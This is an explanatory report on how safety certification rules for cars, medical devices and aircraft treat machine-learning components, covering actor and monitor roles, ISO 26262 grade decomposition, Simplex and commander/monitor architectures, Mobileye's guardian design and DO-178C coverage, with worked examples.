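# How safety certification decides whether machine learning acts or monitors in medical devices, aircraft and cars

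## Monitors, actors and how safety certification works

Safety certification is the process of showing the maker or an outsider that a product is safe enough to use. Medical devices, aircraft and cars all go through some form of it. Most of the rules assume that people specified in writing, in advance, what every part of the product should do. Machine learning breaks that assumption because engineers produce the behaviour by fitting a program to examples. Rules for learned parts differ between industries and often depend on whether the part controls something or monitors another part.

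In cars, machine learning can either drive or monitor a human driver. In the driver-assistance software that the chip maker NVIDIA supplies for the Mercedes-Benz CLA, a neural network does the core driving, while a separate "classical" stack runs alongside it and keeps the car within set limits. With automatic emergency braking, a person drives, and software monitors the road, warns the driver of an imminent collision and brakes if the driver does not respond, as *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Safety Analysis with Generative AI* (2024) describes. This monitoring often uses machine learning. Mobileye, a supplier of camera systems, uses AI to detect pedestrians and vehicles, as its product director Shimon Solodkin explained in DVN's *Mobileye Subject Matter Expert* (2025), a trade-press interview.

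The simple checking code can consist of geometry and thresholds, with no training data, as it does in a research vehicle in Munich. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Pan, Nenchev and colleagues, 2026) describes the vehicle's small embedded computer, which has its own lidar (a laser range scanner) and can apply the brake on its own. The main computer plans the path and steers, and it sends the small computer only the planned path. From that path and the current speed, the small computer draws a corridor as long as the distance the car needs to react and stop, and as wide as the strip the car's body will sweep. It discards every laser return outside the corridor and groups the rest into objects. Then it checks whether an object already blocks the emergency zone, and whether the object will still be in the way when the car arrives and braking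 is now urgent. Conclusive evidence on either check triggers the brake, and weaker evidence on both can together trigger it too.

A monitor with simple code can still make mistakes. In simulated turns with an obstacle at the outer edge of the car's path, Pan and colleagues compared their corridor with two cruder shapes. With the corridor, the monitor detected the obstacle in every trial and prevented every collision. With a parallelogram, it detected the obstacle too late, and with a strip drawn from two points, it often missed the obstacle. Widening the shape makes the monitor mistake curbs and parked cars for obstacles. Any monitor risks both missed hazards, where it fails to respond to danger, and false alarms, where it intervenes when there is no danger.

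### Who decides, and who can stop it

An *actor* is the part of a system that decides or controls what happens by default. A *monitor* watches an actor, human or machine, and can warn, veto or take over. An *adviser* gives a recommendation that a person accepts or rejects.

*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) gives a clear example, from shipping, of machine learning as an adviser. It presents a system for ships taking on compressed hydrogen. If gas leaks, learned models estimate the leak rate and forecast how the cloud will spread, with confidence bounds, for operators in a control room, who decide what to do. A separate emergency shutdown, run by conventional logic, closes the valves once the concentration reaches the flammable limit, regardless of the forecast.

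"By default" refers to the design, so a driver's lapse in attention doesn't change the roles. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the source of levels 0 to 5, uses the same convention. A driver who stops watching the road while adaptive cruise control is on still has the role of driver. One product can also have several monitors. NVIDIA's software for the CLA is a level 2 system, which means the driver is responsible for supervising it, so both a classical stack and a human monitor the learned actor.

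A monitor that only warns does not change who makes the decision, but one that can brake is also an actor while it brakes. SAE International leaves emergency braking outside its levels of driving automation, along with pure warnings, because it is a "momentary intervention" that does not change the driver's role. That is reasonable for classifying who is driving but less helpful for safety, since even brief hard braking on an empty motorway is dangerous. Safety engineers do count such acts, and *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) lists some kinds of unwanted braking among the failures that receive the car industry's most demanding safety grade.

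Human monitors have the same problem. The international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, which the Bureau of Indian Standards republished as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), gives the example of a driver who does not know there is black ice on the road, cannot see why the automated car is going so slowly, and takes over.

### Learned and specified components

Engineers and regulators often contrast machine learning with software they loosely call "deterministic". Once engineers freeze a trained network's parameters, the network computes a fixed function, so the same image gives the same output on the same hardware with the same arithmetic. Some hand-written software is less repeatable, because the timing of its parallel processes can alter the result. According to ISO/IEC TR 5469, many trained models are deterministic and only seem probabilistic because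 they work in environments too varied to describe in full.

The network lacks a written requirement behind each of its behaviours. *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Safety Analysis with Generative AI* gives requirements for emergency braking that include a limit of 300 milliseconds for starting to brake and a warning to the driver at least two seconds before automatic braking. A programmer can write code for either requirement, a reviewer can point to the lines that carry it out, and a tester can test those lines. No such requirement specifies which arrangements of pixels count as a pedestrian. Developers instead rely on their choice of training images and the loss function, the formula that scores the network's errors during training.

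Much of the usual checking depends on that missing sentence. Without it, a reviewer cannot trace a behaviour back to a decision somebody made. Engineers also cannot verify one safety measure separately from the others, because adding night-time images to fix one weakness may change what the network does by day. Structural testing is less useful too, because the structure of ordinary code roughly matches the structure of the problem, while a network's does not. Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024), in *ML meets aerospace*, reviewed the aviation standards for systems, software and hardware and similarly concluded that they do not apply directly to machine learning, partly because data specify the behaviour.

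So the useful distinction is between a *learned component*, whose behaviour engineers fitted to data, and a *specified component*, whose behaviour people wrote down as requirements and code. A component counts as learned whether or not it keeps learning in use. The distinction is blurry, partly because the Bureau of Indian Standards text allows the ordinary safety standards to apply to a simple model fitted to data if an engineer reads off its few parameters and verifies them against what is known about the problem. Many products also combine the two, such as a car in which a learned detector finds pedestrians and a written rule determines when to brake.

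### From hazard to evidence

Certification usually begins with a hazard analysis, in which engineers list the ways a function could fail and judge how bad each failure would be. These judgments set the function's *integrity level*, a grade that determines how much evidence the function needs. A high grade means that failure would do great harm, not that the part is good.

Under the car industry's standard, ISO 26262, engineers combine the severity of the possible injuries, the exposure (how often the dangerous situation arises) and the controllability (how easily the people involved can still avert the harm). They then assign a level from A to D, with D the most demanding, or "QM", for which ordinary quality management is enough. The machine's level is lower if a driver can avert the harm. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) explains that the level attaches to a safety goal, and every requirement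 derived from that goal inherits it. The standard marks each development method as highly recommended, recommended or neutral for that level. Engineers can also use a technique called decomposition to split one demanding requirement between two independent parts, which may each have a lower level.

Aviation has five categories of severity, from catastrophic to no effect, and its letters run the other way, with A for the most severe. The same learned component can need very little evidence or a great deal, depending on its use. Luettig and colleagues give the example of a network that identifies which lamp is on an aircraft's electronic connector. If it detects nothing in the cabin lighting, they see no safety effect, because the emergency lights suffice. If it detects nothing in the emergency lighting, they rate the failure hazardous. Mistaking some other device for a lamp could start a fire,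 which they rate catastrophic.

Some standards tie their advice about AI to the safety grade. IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems, and many industry standards are derived from it. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) reports that IEC 61508 advises against AI at level 2 and above on its four-level scale, because AI may compromise properties such as predictable behaviour and verifiable design. According to the same paper, ISO 26262 does not mention AI.

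The evidence can concern the process or the result. *Process evidence* documents how the team built the product, including the requirements, the reviews, and the links from each requirement to code and from code to tests. A *result test* checks whether the finished product passes a set task, regardless of what is inside. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, uses this kind of test in its rule requiring automatic emergency braking on light vehicles. Process evidence is hard to produce for learned components because they lack requirements to trace, but they are at no particular disadvantage in a result test.

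At the highest safety grades, testing alone is impractical because it would take too long. If failures occur at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per hour, the chance of seeing none in $T$ hours is $e^{-\lambda T}$. A test without failures therefore supports 95% confidence that the rate is below $\lambda$ only once $e^{-\lambda T}$ has fallen to 0.05, which takes about $3/\lambda$ hours. For large airliners, the usual limit on a catastrophic failure is one in a billion flight hours. Showing that by testing alone would take about three billion hours without a failure, or a thousand aircraft flying day and night for more than 340 years. The result would also hold only for conditions like those of the test. Aviation authorities therefore ask for evidence of how people wrote the software, which is the hardest kind of evidence to provide for a learned component.

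### Who approves

Under *self-certification*, the maker declares that the product meets the rules, and the regulator acts afterwards if it does not. Under *third-party assessment*, an outside body examines the product, its paperwork or the maker's quality system. Under *type approval*, an authority approves a representative design before sale, and the maker is responsible for making sure each unit matches it.

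These arrangements mix in practice. NVIDIA runs an accredited inspection lab that assesses how its partners have built its Halos safety system into their vehicles, and the partners can give the certificate to the bodies that handle type approval. Because NVIDIA also sells Halos, trust in the lab's assessments depends heavily on its accreditation.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Most devices in the lowest class go on sale without prior review. Most in the middle class need clearance, which the maker usually gets by showing that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Devices in the highest class generally need full approval based on clinical evidence. In the EU, the maker works out the class from the device's stated intended purpose. Makers can declare conformity themselves for most devices in the lowest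 class. For higher classes, a notified body, which is an assessment organisation designated by a member state, must examine the quality system and the technical file before the device can carry the CE mark.

Aircraft face the most thorough review before use. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the US and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) each issue a type certificate for a design, and each aircraft then needs its own certificate of airworthiness. The FAA delegates much of the work to authorised staff inside the manufacturers, and EASA relies heavily on design organisations it has approved. Applicants can show compliance by following accepted standards, such as DO-178C for software, or they may propose another way.

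The American and EU systems differ for cars. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards and need no approval before sale. NHTSA buys and tests cars, investigates defects and can order recalls. In the EU, a national authority grants type approval after a technical service runs or witnesses tests, and the approval is valid across the Union. ISO 26262 is an industry standard in both places and is not itself a law.

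### Where the role enters

ISO/IEC TR 5469 explicitly grades AI by its role. Usage level A1 covers AI that can make automated decisions inside a safety system, and A2 covers AI inside such a system that cannot, for instance in diagnostics. (B1 and B2 cover AI used only as a development tool.) At level C the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, and at level D engineers have separated it well enough that it has no effect. A second scale grades how far known methods can assure the technology. For technology that nobody yet knows how to assure, the Bureau of Indian Standards text gives no adequate set of methods at any level from A1 to C. At level D the ordinary safety standards are enough, even for a model that keeps learning in use.

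That is a strong reason to put a learned component at level D, and Flehmig and colleagues put their hydrogen forecaster there, reasoning that the shutdown works independently of it. The placement looks doubtful, because the forecaster is meant to let operators act early and avoid a shutdown, and the example given for level C is an AI technique that changes how often a safety system has to step in. At level C, its builders would probably have to provide more evidence. The scheme is only guidance so far. Part 3 of its planned successor, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, was still a committee draft when comments closed in April 2026.

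Do the binding rules for medical devices, aircraft and cars move machine learning between acting and monitoring in the same way, or would engineers have divided the work like this without them? Is the result safer? A simple monitor is easier to verify than the network it checks, but it may also detect less. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) call the limited performance of such monitors a major bottleneck and propose letting the monitor use the learned component's outputs, which designs of this kind typically prohibit. A learned monitor over a human driver may recognise dangers that nobody could have written a rule for, but it can also brake when there is no danger.

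## How a simple monitor eases the approval of a learned actor

The decomposition rules in ISO 26262 give car makers a strong reason to put a simple monitor over a learned actor. When engineers split a requirement between two parts, these rules allow one part to have no safety grade. A maker that cannot produce the evidence a grade requires for a neural network can leave the network ungraded and concentrate on a checker small enough to verify.

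### How engineers split a grade

The scores for a hazard run from S1 to S3 for severity, E1 to E4 for exposure and C1 to C3 for controllability, and higher is worse. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* has a table that turns these scores into grades, which is equivalent to adding them up. A total of 10, which requires the worst score on all three, gives D. A total of 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM, which means no safety grade. Lowering a score by one lowers the grade by one, and a maker can do that by, for instance, keeping an automated car out of the snow.

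Decomposition divides the work of meeting a hazard's grade without changing the grade. Part 9 of the standard's first edition (ISO, 2011) allows engineers to split a D requirement into C and A, B and B, or D and QM. They mark each share with the original grade in brackets, so a component marked A(D) meets grade A and helps to achieve a grade D goal. The current edition (ISO, 2018) keeps decomposition and adds guidance on failures that several components share. ISO has listed this edition for revision since July 2024.

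If QM counts as 0, A as 1, B as 2, C as 3 and D as 4, the shares in a permitted split must add up to the original grade. *Assisted Assignment of Automotive Safety Requirements*, by Azevedo, Parker and colleagues, uses this rule to automate the splitting. The rule is a convention based on how probabilities combine. It would be exactly right if each step up in grade meant, say, a tenfold cut in the chance of failure, because the chances of independent failures multiply and so their exponents add. But the grades measure how strict the development was, and Azevedo and colleagues point out that nobody has good methods for estimating the probability of software failure.

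Cost alone would give an ordinary project little reason to choose D and QM. Azevedo and colleagues illustrate their tool with rough costs of 10 for a grade A part, 20 for B, 40 for C and 50 for D, because anecdotal evidence puts the biggest jump between B and C. On those figures, two B parts cost 40, while a D part with a QM partner costs 50, the same as a single D part. The D and QM split makes sense when one part cannot reach even grade A at a reasonable price, which is often true of a neural network. Every other split of D requires at least grade A from both parts, and *Safely Entering the Deep* (2018) concludes that some of the standard's process requirements cannot apply to learned software units.

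*Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (Morikawa and Matsubara, 2020) sets out five ways to fit a learned component into the existing standards. A maker could build three or more networks with different models, data and teams, document the training process, measure the rate of dangerous failures, or point to a long record of use. Each of these four requires the maker to show either how people built the learned component or how reliable its output is. The fifth, an independent monitor, is attractive because it requires neither. The paper also assesses four techniques for explaining what a model does, and rates none of them better than partly capable of supplying the missing requirements, traceability or internal testing.

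### Do not steer into an obstacle

Suppose engineers have given grade D to the hazard that an automated car steers into an obstacle. In *Formal Verification of an Approach for Systematic False Positive Mitigation*, Mehmed, Steiner and Čaušević describe a design that fits this case. A planner, called the commander, perceives the road and proposes a trajectory. The monitor uses its own perception to work out the free space around the car. A checking block tests whether the proposed trajectory lies entirely inside that space. If it does, the block passes the trajectory to the steering and brakes. Otherwise, the block withholds it and a backup system takes over.

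Under the split into D and QM, the checker is graded D and the planner QM. When one part does a job and another guards it, ISO recommends giving the guard the higher grade, and notes that guards are generally smaller and less complex. The planner still has a safety requirement, in this case to plan only paths clear of obstacles, but ordinary quality management can be enough to meet it. Morikawa and Matsubara go slightly further and treat the learned component as not safety-related once an independent monitor has taken over its original grade.

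Splitting the requirement lowers the grade only if the two parts are sufficiently independent and each can meet the original requirement by itself. Without sufficient independence, both inherit grade D, as *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) also explains. Two copies of the same program are generally not independent enough, because they contain the same mistakes. The same is true of a checker that takes its list of obstacles from the planner's network, because both then miss any pedestrian the network misses. The small computer in the Munich research vehicle is much closer to independent because it has its own lidar and its own access to the brake. Engineers normally argue for independence on paper during design, although *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (2026) cites earlier work that verifies it while the system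 is running, so that a vehicle can accept new components.

Mehmed and colleagues assume grade D only for the block that does the checking. That isn't enough to free the planner from its grade, as the sum used by Azevedo and colleagues makes clear. A crash requires the planner to propose a bad path and the monitor to let it through. The monitor can let it through because the checking block fails, or because its perception reports free space where there is an obstacle. Each pair of failures has to add up to 4:

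$$g_{\text{planner}} + g_{\text{checking}} \ge 4, \qquad g_{\text{planner}} + g_{\text{perception}} \ge 4.$$

If the planner's grade is 0, both of the others must be 4. If the monitor's perception can reach only A, the planner has to reach C. A maker can therefore use an ungraded planner only if it can detect obstacles to grade D, and obstacle detection is the task for which engineers most often use machine learning. Written rules can group lidar returns without machine learning, but recognising a pedestrian in a camera image usually requires it. Mehmed and colleagues expect their monitor's perception to be less complex and safer than the planner's, but their proof does not cover missed hazards.

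They do prove a result about false alarms. A monitor with coarser perception represents obstacles as larger than they are and so rejects some safe paths. To avoid this, they have the monitor send its map of free space to the planner, which then plans only within the area marked free on both maps. An error in the monitor's map can shrink the planner's area but never enlarge it, so the exchange does not make a sound planner unsafe. The planner never sends its map to the monitor, so the monitor's checks stay independent.

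The checker also has to cover every hazard that needs a grade. For example, a car that runs a red light into an empty junction passes the obstacle test. In the scheme used by Azevedo and colleagues, a failure that can cause a hazard on its own takes that hazard's full grade, so the planner would get whatever grade the engineers gave to running red lights. The maker must then add a check for red lights or give up on the ungraded planner. The number of checks grows quickly. *SafetyNet* (2021) used a fallback layer that replaced a learned planner's trajectory if the trajectory went off the drivable surface, hit a fixed obstacle or the predicted path of another road user, left an infeasible gap to other traffic, or changed the steering more abruptly than the car could manage.

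Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, offers a useful test for designs like these in a paper with two co-authors, excerpted on his blog Safe Autonomy (2019). He calls the actor the doer and the monitor the checker. Designers assume that the doer is malicious, knows every detail of the design and tries to cause harm. If it could succeed, it is safety-relevant and needs a suitable grade. The test is severe, since nobody expects the doer to be malicious, but it catches mistakes that are easy to make. For example, some designs rely on a regular "heartbeat" signal to show that the doer is working, but a timer can keep sending that signal after most of the doer's software has crashed.

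Koopman also warns against letting the doer override the checker. Designers may be tempted to allow this because a simple checker is usually too restrictive. It may require such a wide margin around obstacles that the car cannot enter an alley only slightly wider than itself. But if the doer can override that limit, it becomes safety-critical again. The alternative is a more permissive checker, but it is more complex, and all of that complexity needs high-grade evidence. This trade-off limits how much the maker can save.

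The standard also sets conditions for what happens after a rejection. Switching off the faulty part is enough for some hazards, but a car travelling at 120 km/h still needs something to steer it after the checker has blocked its planner. In such cases ISO requires evidence that the remaining parts will be available. Decomposition generally does not apply to the element that switches between channels, so the switch keeps the full grade.

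### Simplex and commander/monitor pairs

Lui Sha and colleagues proposed the Simplex architecture in 1994, before ISO 26262 and deep learning. It runs an untrusted controller under supervision so that engineers can test new, complex controllers on safety-critical systems. *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2026) describes its three parts. A high-performance controller runs the system by default, without any guarantee of safety. A safe controller is simple and may do little more than stop the system. A safety monitor determines when to switch from one to the other.

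For some machines, engineers can work out mathematically when to switch. Nesti and colleagues tested the design on a Furuta pendulum, a rod that a motor balances upright by swinging a horizontal arm. Let $x$ be the list of angles and speeds that describe how far the pendulum is from balance. Engineers look for an ellipsoid

$$\{x : x^\top P x \le 1\}$$

in which the matrix $P$ is such that the safe controller can bring the pendulum back to balance from any point inside. The neural network may do as it likes while the state is well within the ellipsoid. As the state nears the boundary, the monitor switches, because beyond it the safe controller may no longer be able to recover. The monitor needs to multiply a few numbers and compare the result with 1, and it needs to know nothing about the network.

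Nobody can write down a comparable set for a busy street, because the equations would have to include everything that other people might do. For their second machine, a small wheeled rover, Nesti and colleagues instead used a safety envelope: limits on things such as speed and the distance to nearby obstacles. Most monitors for cars are of this kind. Their code can be as simple as that of the pendulum's monitor, but the proof behind the limits is weaker.

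Commander/monitor pairs come from fault-tolerant computing and have long been used in aircraft. In a traditional pair, such as those in Airbus flight-control computers, both channels calculate the same command and the system disconnects if they disagree. That works when people can write the calculation twice. In the version for cars, the monitor only tests whether the planner's trajectory is acceptable, which is much easier than calculating one. Aviation engineers call the general approach run-time assurance.

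*Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) applies the same approach to self-driving cars. Its run-time monitor is part of a "small trusted base" that also includes the sensor hardware, the low-level control and the actuators. Including these other parts is helpful because a correct veto has no effect if the brake fails to respond.

Sha and colleagues proposed Simplex 17 years before ISO published its decomposition clause, so the clause cannot be the origin of the design. The clause greatly reduced the paperwork for a design that control engineers already liked.

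### External safeguards in medical software

IEC 62304, the international standard for medical device software, can similarly ease approval through its three safety classes. Under the version amended in 2015, the maker assumes that the software will fail and assesses what harm could still follow after safeguards outside the software take effect. If no unacceptable risk remains, the software is in class A. If one does, the software is in class B if the worst likely harm is a non-serious injury, and class C if someone could die or be seriously injured.

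The class determines how much the maker has to document. Class C requires a detailed design for each software unit, which is hard to write for a neural network because people did not design its individual parts. Class B requires an architecture and tests of the units, and class A requires neither.

In a hypothetical infusion pump, a learned program sets the flow of a strong painkiller. An overdose could kill, so the program starts in class C. If the maker adds a mechanical limiter that makes a dangerous flow impossible, and the worst remaining result is temporary pain, the program can drop to class B. If the pump instead delivers a drug that maintains blood pressure, too little can also kill. The limiter doesn't prevent an underdose, so the program stays in class C. As with the red light, the safeguard has to cover every serious hazard.

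The medical standard is looser than ISO 26262 because it allows the external safeguard to be a clinical procedure, such as a nurse checking the dose, as well as hardware or a separate software system. A maker can therefore lower the class of its software by relying on a person as the monitor. ISO 26262 also takes people into account, but earlier, through the controllability score.

### Failures without a malfunction

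Safety grades in ISO 26262 concern malfunctions. The standard excludes nominal performance, meaning how well a system does its job when every part works as designed. This exclusion matters for machine learning because a network whose code, memory and chip are all in order can still fail to recognise an overturned lorry, and that failure is not a malfunction under the standard.

ISO 21448 covers this gap. Engineers use it to assess the "safety of the intended functionality", looking for harm that arises because a function is not good enough for the situation. It applies where a car's safety depends on perceiving its surroundings through sensors and algorithms, including emergency braking and driving automation from level 1 to level 5. It covers monitors as well as actors. Makers need it because a checker can meet grade D and have no coding errors, yet still miss a low obstacle because its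 lidar scans above it.

ISO/PAS 8800 (ISO, 2024) is a specification that builds on both standards to provide guidance for AI in road vehicles. It adapts ISO 26262 for malfunctions and extends ISO 21448 for inadequate performance, adding a model of how such inadequacies arise in AI systems. It also has a wider scope than ISO 21448. For example, it covers an engine controller that uses AI to improve its own performance, which ISO 21448 excludes because the controller does not perceive its surroundings.

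The specification has no detailed checklist for making a network acceptable at grade D, on the grounds that applications are too varied, and the technology changes too fast, for detailed requirements on process or product. The maker instead has to build an argument for its own project, with evidence on matters such as the data, the testing and the performance in use. A learned component can therefore be approved on its own merits, but approval is less predictable than for a conventional checker because an assessor has to judge the argument as a whole.

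ISO/PAS 8800 applies to any AI that can be expected to have safety requirements, whether it performs the function itself or acts as a safety mechanism. Under ISO 26262, an ungraded planner still has a safety requirement after the split, so a strict reader would apply ISO/PAS 8800 to it. A maker that follows Morikawa and Matsubara in calling the planner "non-safety-related" would probably disagree. If the strict reading prevails, a monitor saves the maker less work than you would expect from the grades.

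Learned monitors benefit more clearly from ISO/PAS 8800. When a safety requirement is split between a monitor and the part it guards, ISO 26262 steers the monitor towards the highest grade. Before ISO/PAS 8800, makers had no car-specific guidance from ISO on how to argue that a learned monitor meets such a grade.

Outside the car industry, the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) covers three uses of AI. Developers can put AI inside a safety function, as when a network decides that a machine must stop because a person is too close. They can use a conventional safety function to guard equipment that AI controls. Or they can use AI to help design and develop a safety function, for instance to write code that engineers then verify in the usual way.

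AI-controlled equipment fits most easily into the existing rules when a conventional function guards it. According to the report, established functional safety standards do not cover AI, and some explicitly forbid it. A maker that keeps AI out of the safety function can still use those standards for the guard. The report also covers ways to detect when to switch away from an AI component, supervision functions that keep behaviour within safe limits, and redundancy.

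The planned successor, the TS 22440 series, keeps the same three uses. According to ISO/IEC's *New Work Item Proposal* for part 2, the guidance part, the series will extend the use of AI as a tool to include verifying safety functions and will consider how security threats can affect safety. A joint group of AI and functional safety specialists is writing it. Part 3, an ISO/IEC committee draft, will contain example applications. A committee can still change a draft substantially at that stage, so makers cannot yet rely on the series for approval.

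### NVIDIA's two stacks

NVIDIA's driving software divides fairly clearly into learned and conventional parts. The learned part is the end-to-end stack, which runs Alpamayo, a model that takes in camera images and language and produces driving actions. NVIDIA pairs it with a "safety-certified perception and planning stack", the classical stack that provides the guardrails in the Mercedes-Benz CLA. The company's product description doesn't give a grade for either stack or specify whether the classical stack detects pedestrians and vehicles with its own neural networks, as camera-based systems usually do. If it does, "classical" describes how the stack plans and checks, and part of the monitor is also learned.

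The classical stack may do more than veto the AI's path. Sarah Tariq, an NVIDIA vice president, said the two stacks run in parallel and the car picks the safest and most comfortable path, which is usually the AI's, according to RoboHorizon's *Nvidia's AI Driver Hits the Road in a Mercedes, No LiDAR Needed* (2026), an article on a technology news site. A choice between two planners is harder to verify than a test of one planner's path against fixed limits, especially if comfort counts in the choice. Under ISO 26262, the element that chooses would generally keep the full grade.

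RoboHorizon also reports that the whole system runs on a single chip and without lidar. The two stacks can still be independent on shared hardware, but the maker has to show that a fault in one cannot spread to the other. Nesti and colleagues faced the same problem with their pendulum and rover, which ran the network and the safety functions on one chip. They separated the two with a hypervisor, a thin layer of software that gives each side its own share of the processor and memory and limits how long messages between them can take. This isolation protects against crashes and delays, but not against both stacks misreading the same camera image. In a level 2 car, the driver is the remaining safeguard against that.

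### Mobileye's primary, guardian and fallback

Mobileye instead divides the work among three systems. According to Mobileye, the primary system produces a trajectory, and the guardian, which produces none itself, judges whether that trajectory is safe and feasible. The car follows the trajectory if the guardian accepts it, and otherwise follows one from the fallback, a second complete driving system.

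The scheme grew out of majority voting. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Mobileye proposed three sub-systems, each using different technology, with the car following any answer that two of them agree on. Voting works for a yes-or-no question, such as whether to brake, but fails when the systems can give three different answers, for instance about the shape of a lane. A guardian turns the problem back into a yes-or-no question about the primary's answer.

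The result is as reliable as a majority vote, and the reason takes only a few steps. Suppose each system is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$. If only the primary is wrong, the guardian rejects it and the fallback is right. If only the guardian is wrong, it rejects a good answer and the car follows a good fallback. If only the fallback is wrong, the car never uses it. An error therefore needs at least two of the three to be wrong together. If their failures are independent, the probability of that is

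$$3\varepsilon^2(1-\varepsilon) + \varepsilon^3 \approx 3\varepsilon^2,$$

which agrees with the rate of order $\varepsilon^2$ on Mobileye's slides. Systems that are each wrong once in a thousand cases would together be wrong about three times in a million.

Using several independent systems could greatly reduce the amount of testing. *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2024), written by the company's technology chief and chief executive, describes the mean time between failures as a key benchmark for self-driving so far. The 2017 paper estimates that validating a complete system directly would take more than a billion hours of testing, or a year of driving by 3.3 million cars. With three independent systems, each can fail about once in 55,000 hours and still give a combined rate of one error in a billion hours. Showing that a system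 meets this lower requirement with 95% confidence takes roughly 160,000 hours without a failure.

In its public account, Mobileye assigns the three roles by function and does not specify that the guardian is conventional code and the primary is learned. In its example of a braking decision, a camera is the primary, radar the guardian and lidar the fallback, and any of these could use learned perception. The clearest conventional part of the whole design, which Mobileye calls a "compound AI system", is elsewhere, in the analytic calculations that work alongside learned components. These include the time to contact with another object and Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of written formulas for matters such as the minimum safe distance to the car ahead.

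The case for Mobileye's design depends mostly on different systems failing at different times, whereas the case for a conventional checker over an ungraded planner depends on people being able to verify the checker. In ISO 26262 terms, Mobileye's approach looks more like splitting D into B and B, with each part doing a substantial share, than into D and QM. The 2017 paper allows for some correlation by adding a factor $c$ to the bound, making it $3c\varepsilon^2$. If two systems fail together a hundred times as often as chance would suggest, each must be ten times as reliable to reach the same combined rate. Measuring $c$ is difficult because joint failures are so rare that observing enough of them could take as much driving as the method was meant to avoid. Cameras, radar and lidar fail for different physical reasons, which supports a low value of $c$, but an error in a shared map could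 mislead all three.

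## How aircraft software rules treat learned components

Adding a monitor reduces the evidence required for a learned component that acts, but by less in aviation than in cars. If the joint failure of two independent parts would be catastrophic, the part held to the lower standard must still meet a middle assurance grade. That grade requires engineers to account for how the program works internally as well as for its results. American and European bodies are writing rules that would let learned components meet the grade with a different kind of evidence. For now, the drafts exclude learned components from the top two grades.

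### Every line needs a requirement

DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA published in 2011, grades software from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. An applicant must meet 71 objectives at level A, 69 at B, 62 at C, 26 at D and none at E. One objective is to show that the source code complies with the detailed design.

The biggest drop in that list by far is between C and D, and most of what disappears concerns the inside of the program. At level D, engineers write high-level requirements, which describe what the software must do, and test the finished program against them. From level C upwards, they also write low-level requirements, which are detailed enough to code from without further information. Reviewers then trace each high-level requirement down to lines of code, and trace each line back up to a requirement to catch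 code that no requirement calls for.

A trained network could plausibly meet much of level D, but it has difficulty meeting level C because its design consists of weights, and no engineer can explain why one weight in the third layer should be 0.0317 and not 0.0412. SAE International's committee on AI in aviation works on this problem with its counterpart at EUROCAE, the European body for aviation equipment standards. In *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, published by SAE International in 2021, they set out the gaps in the existing standards.

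### Full coverage of a faulty network

DO-178C also requires engineers to measure how much of the code their tests exercise. At level C, the tests must run every statement. At level B, they must also make every decision come out both true and false, and at level A they must also show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself.

A very small network is enough to show how little these measures reveal about learned behaviour. Suppose the network should warn a pilot whenever another aircraft is within 2 km. Its only input is the distance $d$ in kilometres, and it has two hidden neurons:

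$$h_1 = \max(0,\ 2-d), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\ 0.5-d), \qquad y = h_1 - 5h_2.$$

It warns when $y$ is above zero.

Two tests, at $d = 3$ and $d = 0.3$, run every statement in this code and take all three decisions both ways. Each decision has only one condition, so the tests also satisfy the level A measure. At $d = 3$ both neurons give 0, so $y$ is 0 and the network correctly gives no warning. At $d = 0.3$ the neurons give 1.7 and 0.2, so $y$ is 0.7 and the network correctly warns. But at $d = 0.1$ the neurons give 1.9 and 0.4, so $y$ is −0.1 and the network gives no warning. It never warns about an aircraft closer than 125 metres, when a warning matters most.

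Engineers could apply a stricter measure by testing every combination of active neurons. Three combinations can occur here: neither neuron, the first alone, or both. A third test, at $d = 1$, covers the last one, and the network passes it too. The fault is in a combination the tests have already covered, because both neurons are active at 0.3 km and at 0.1 km. The error is the number 5, and the code would look the same with any other number in its place.

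Full coverage doesn't prove ordinary code correct either, but engineers learn more from it. A programmer who wanted different behaviour below 125 metres would normally write a branch for it. Tests drawn from the requirements would not run that branch, and a reviewer would ask why it was there. In a network, the odd behaviour comes from weights that every test uses. An extra test at $d = 0$ would have caught this fault, but only because the network has a single input with an obvious lower limit. A network that reads camera images has millions of inputs, and nobody can list the boundaries worth testing.

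### The minimum grade for the weaker part

DO-178C starts from a level that engineers have already assigned under SAE International's ARP4754. To assign it, they look for every set of errors that could together cause a failure. If an error in one part could cause the failure alone, that part takes the full level. If the failure requires errors in two independent parts, engineers may split the requirement between them, as car makers do, but with less freedom. The most demanding level is A for aircraft and D for cars.

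| Hazard | One part alone | Two independent parts |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, catastrophic | A | A and C, or B and B |
| Aircraft, hazardous | B | B and D, or C and C |
| Car, most severe | D | D and QM, C and A, or B and B |

The weaker aircraft part may need a higher level than the table shows if it can do serious harm by itself, but never a lower one. Under a catastrophic hazard it therefore has to reach at least level C, whereas the weaker part in a car can be QM.

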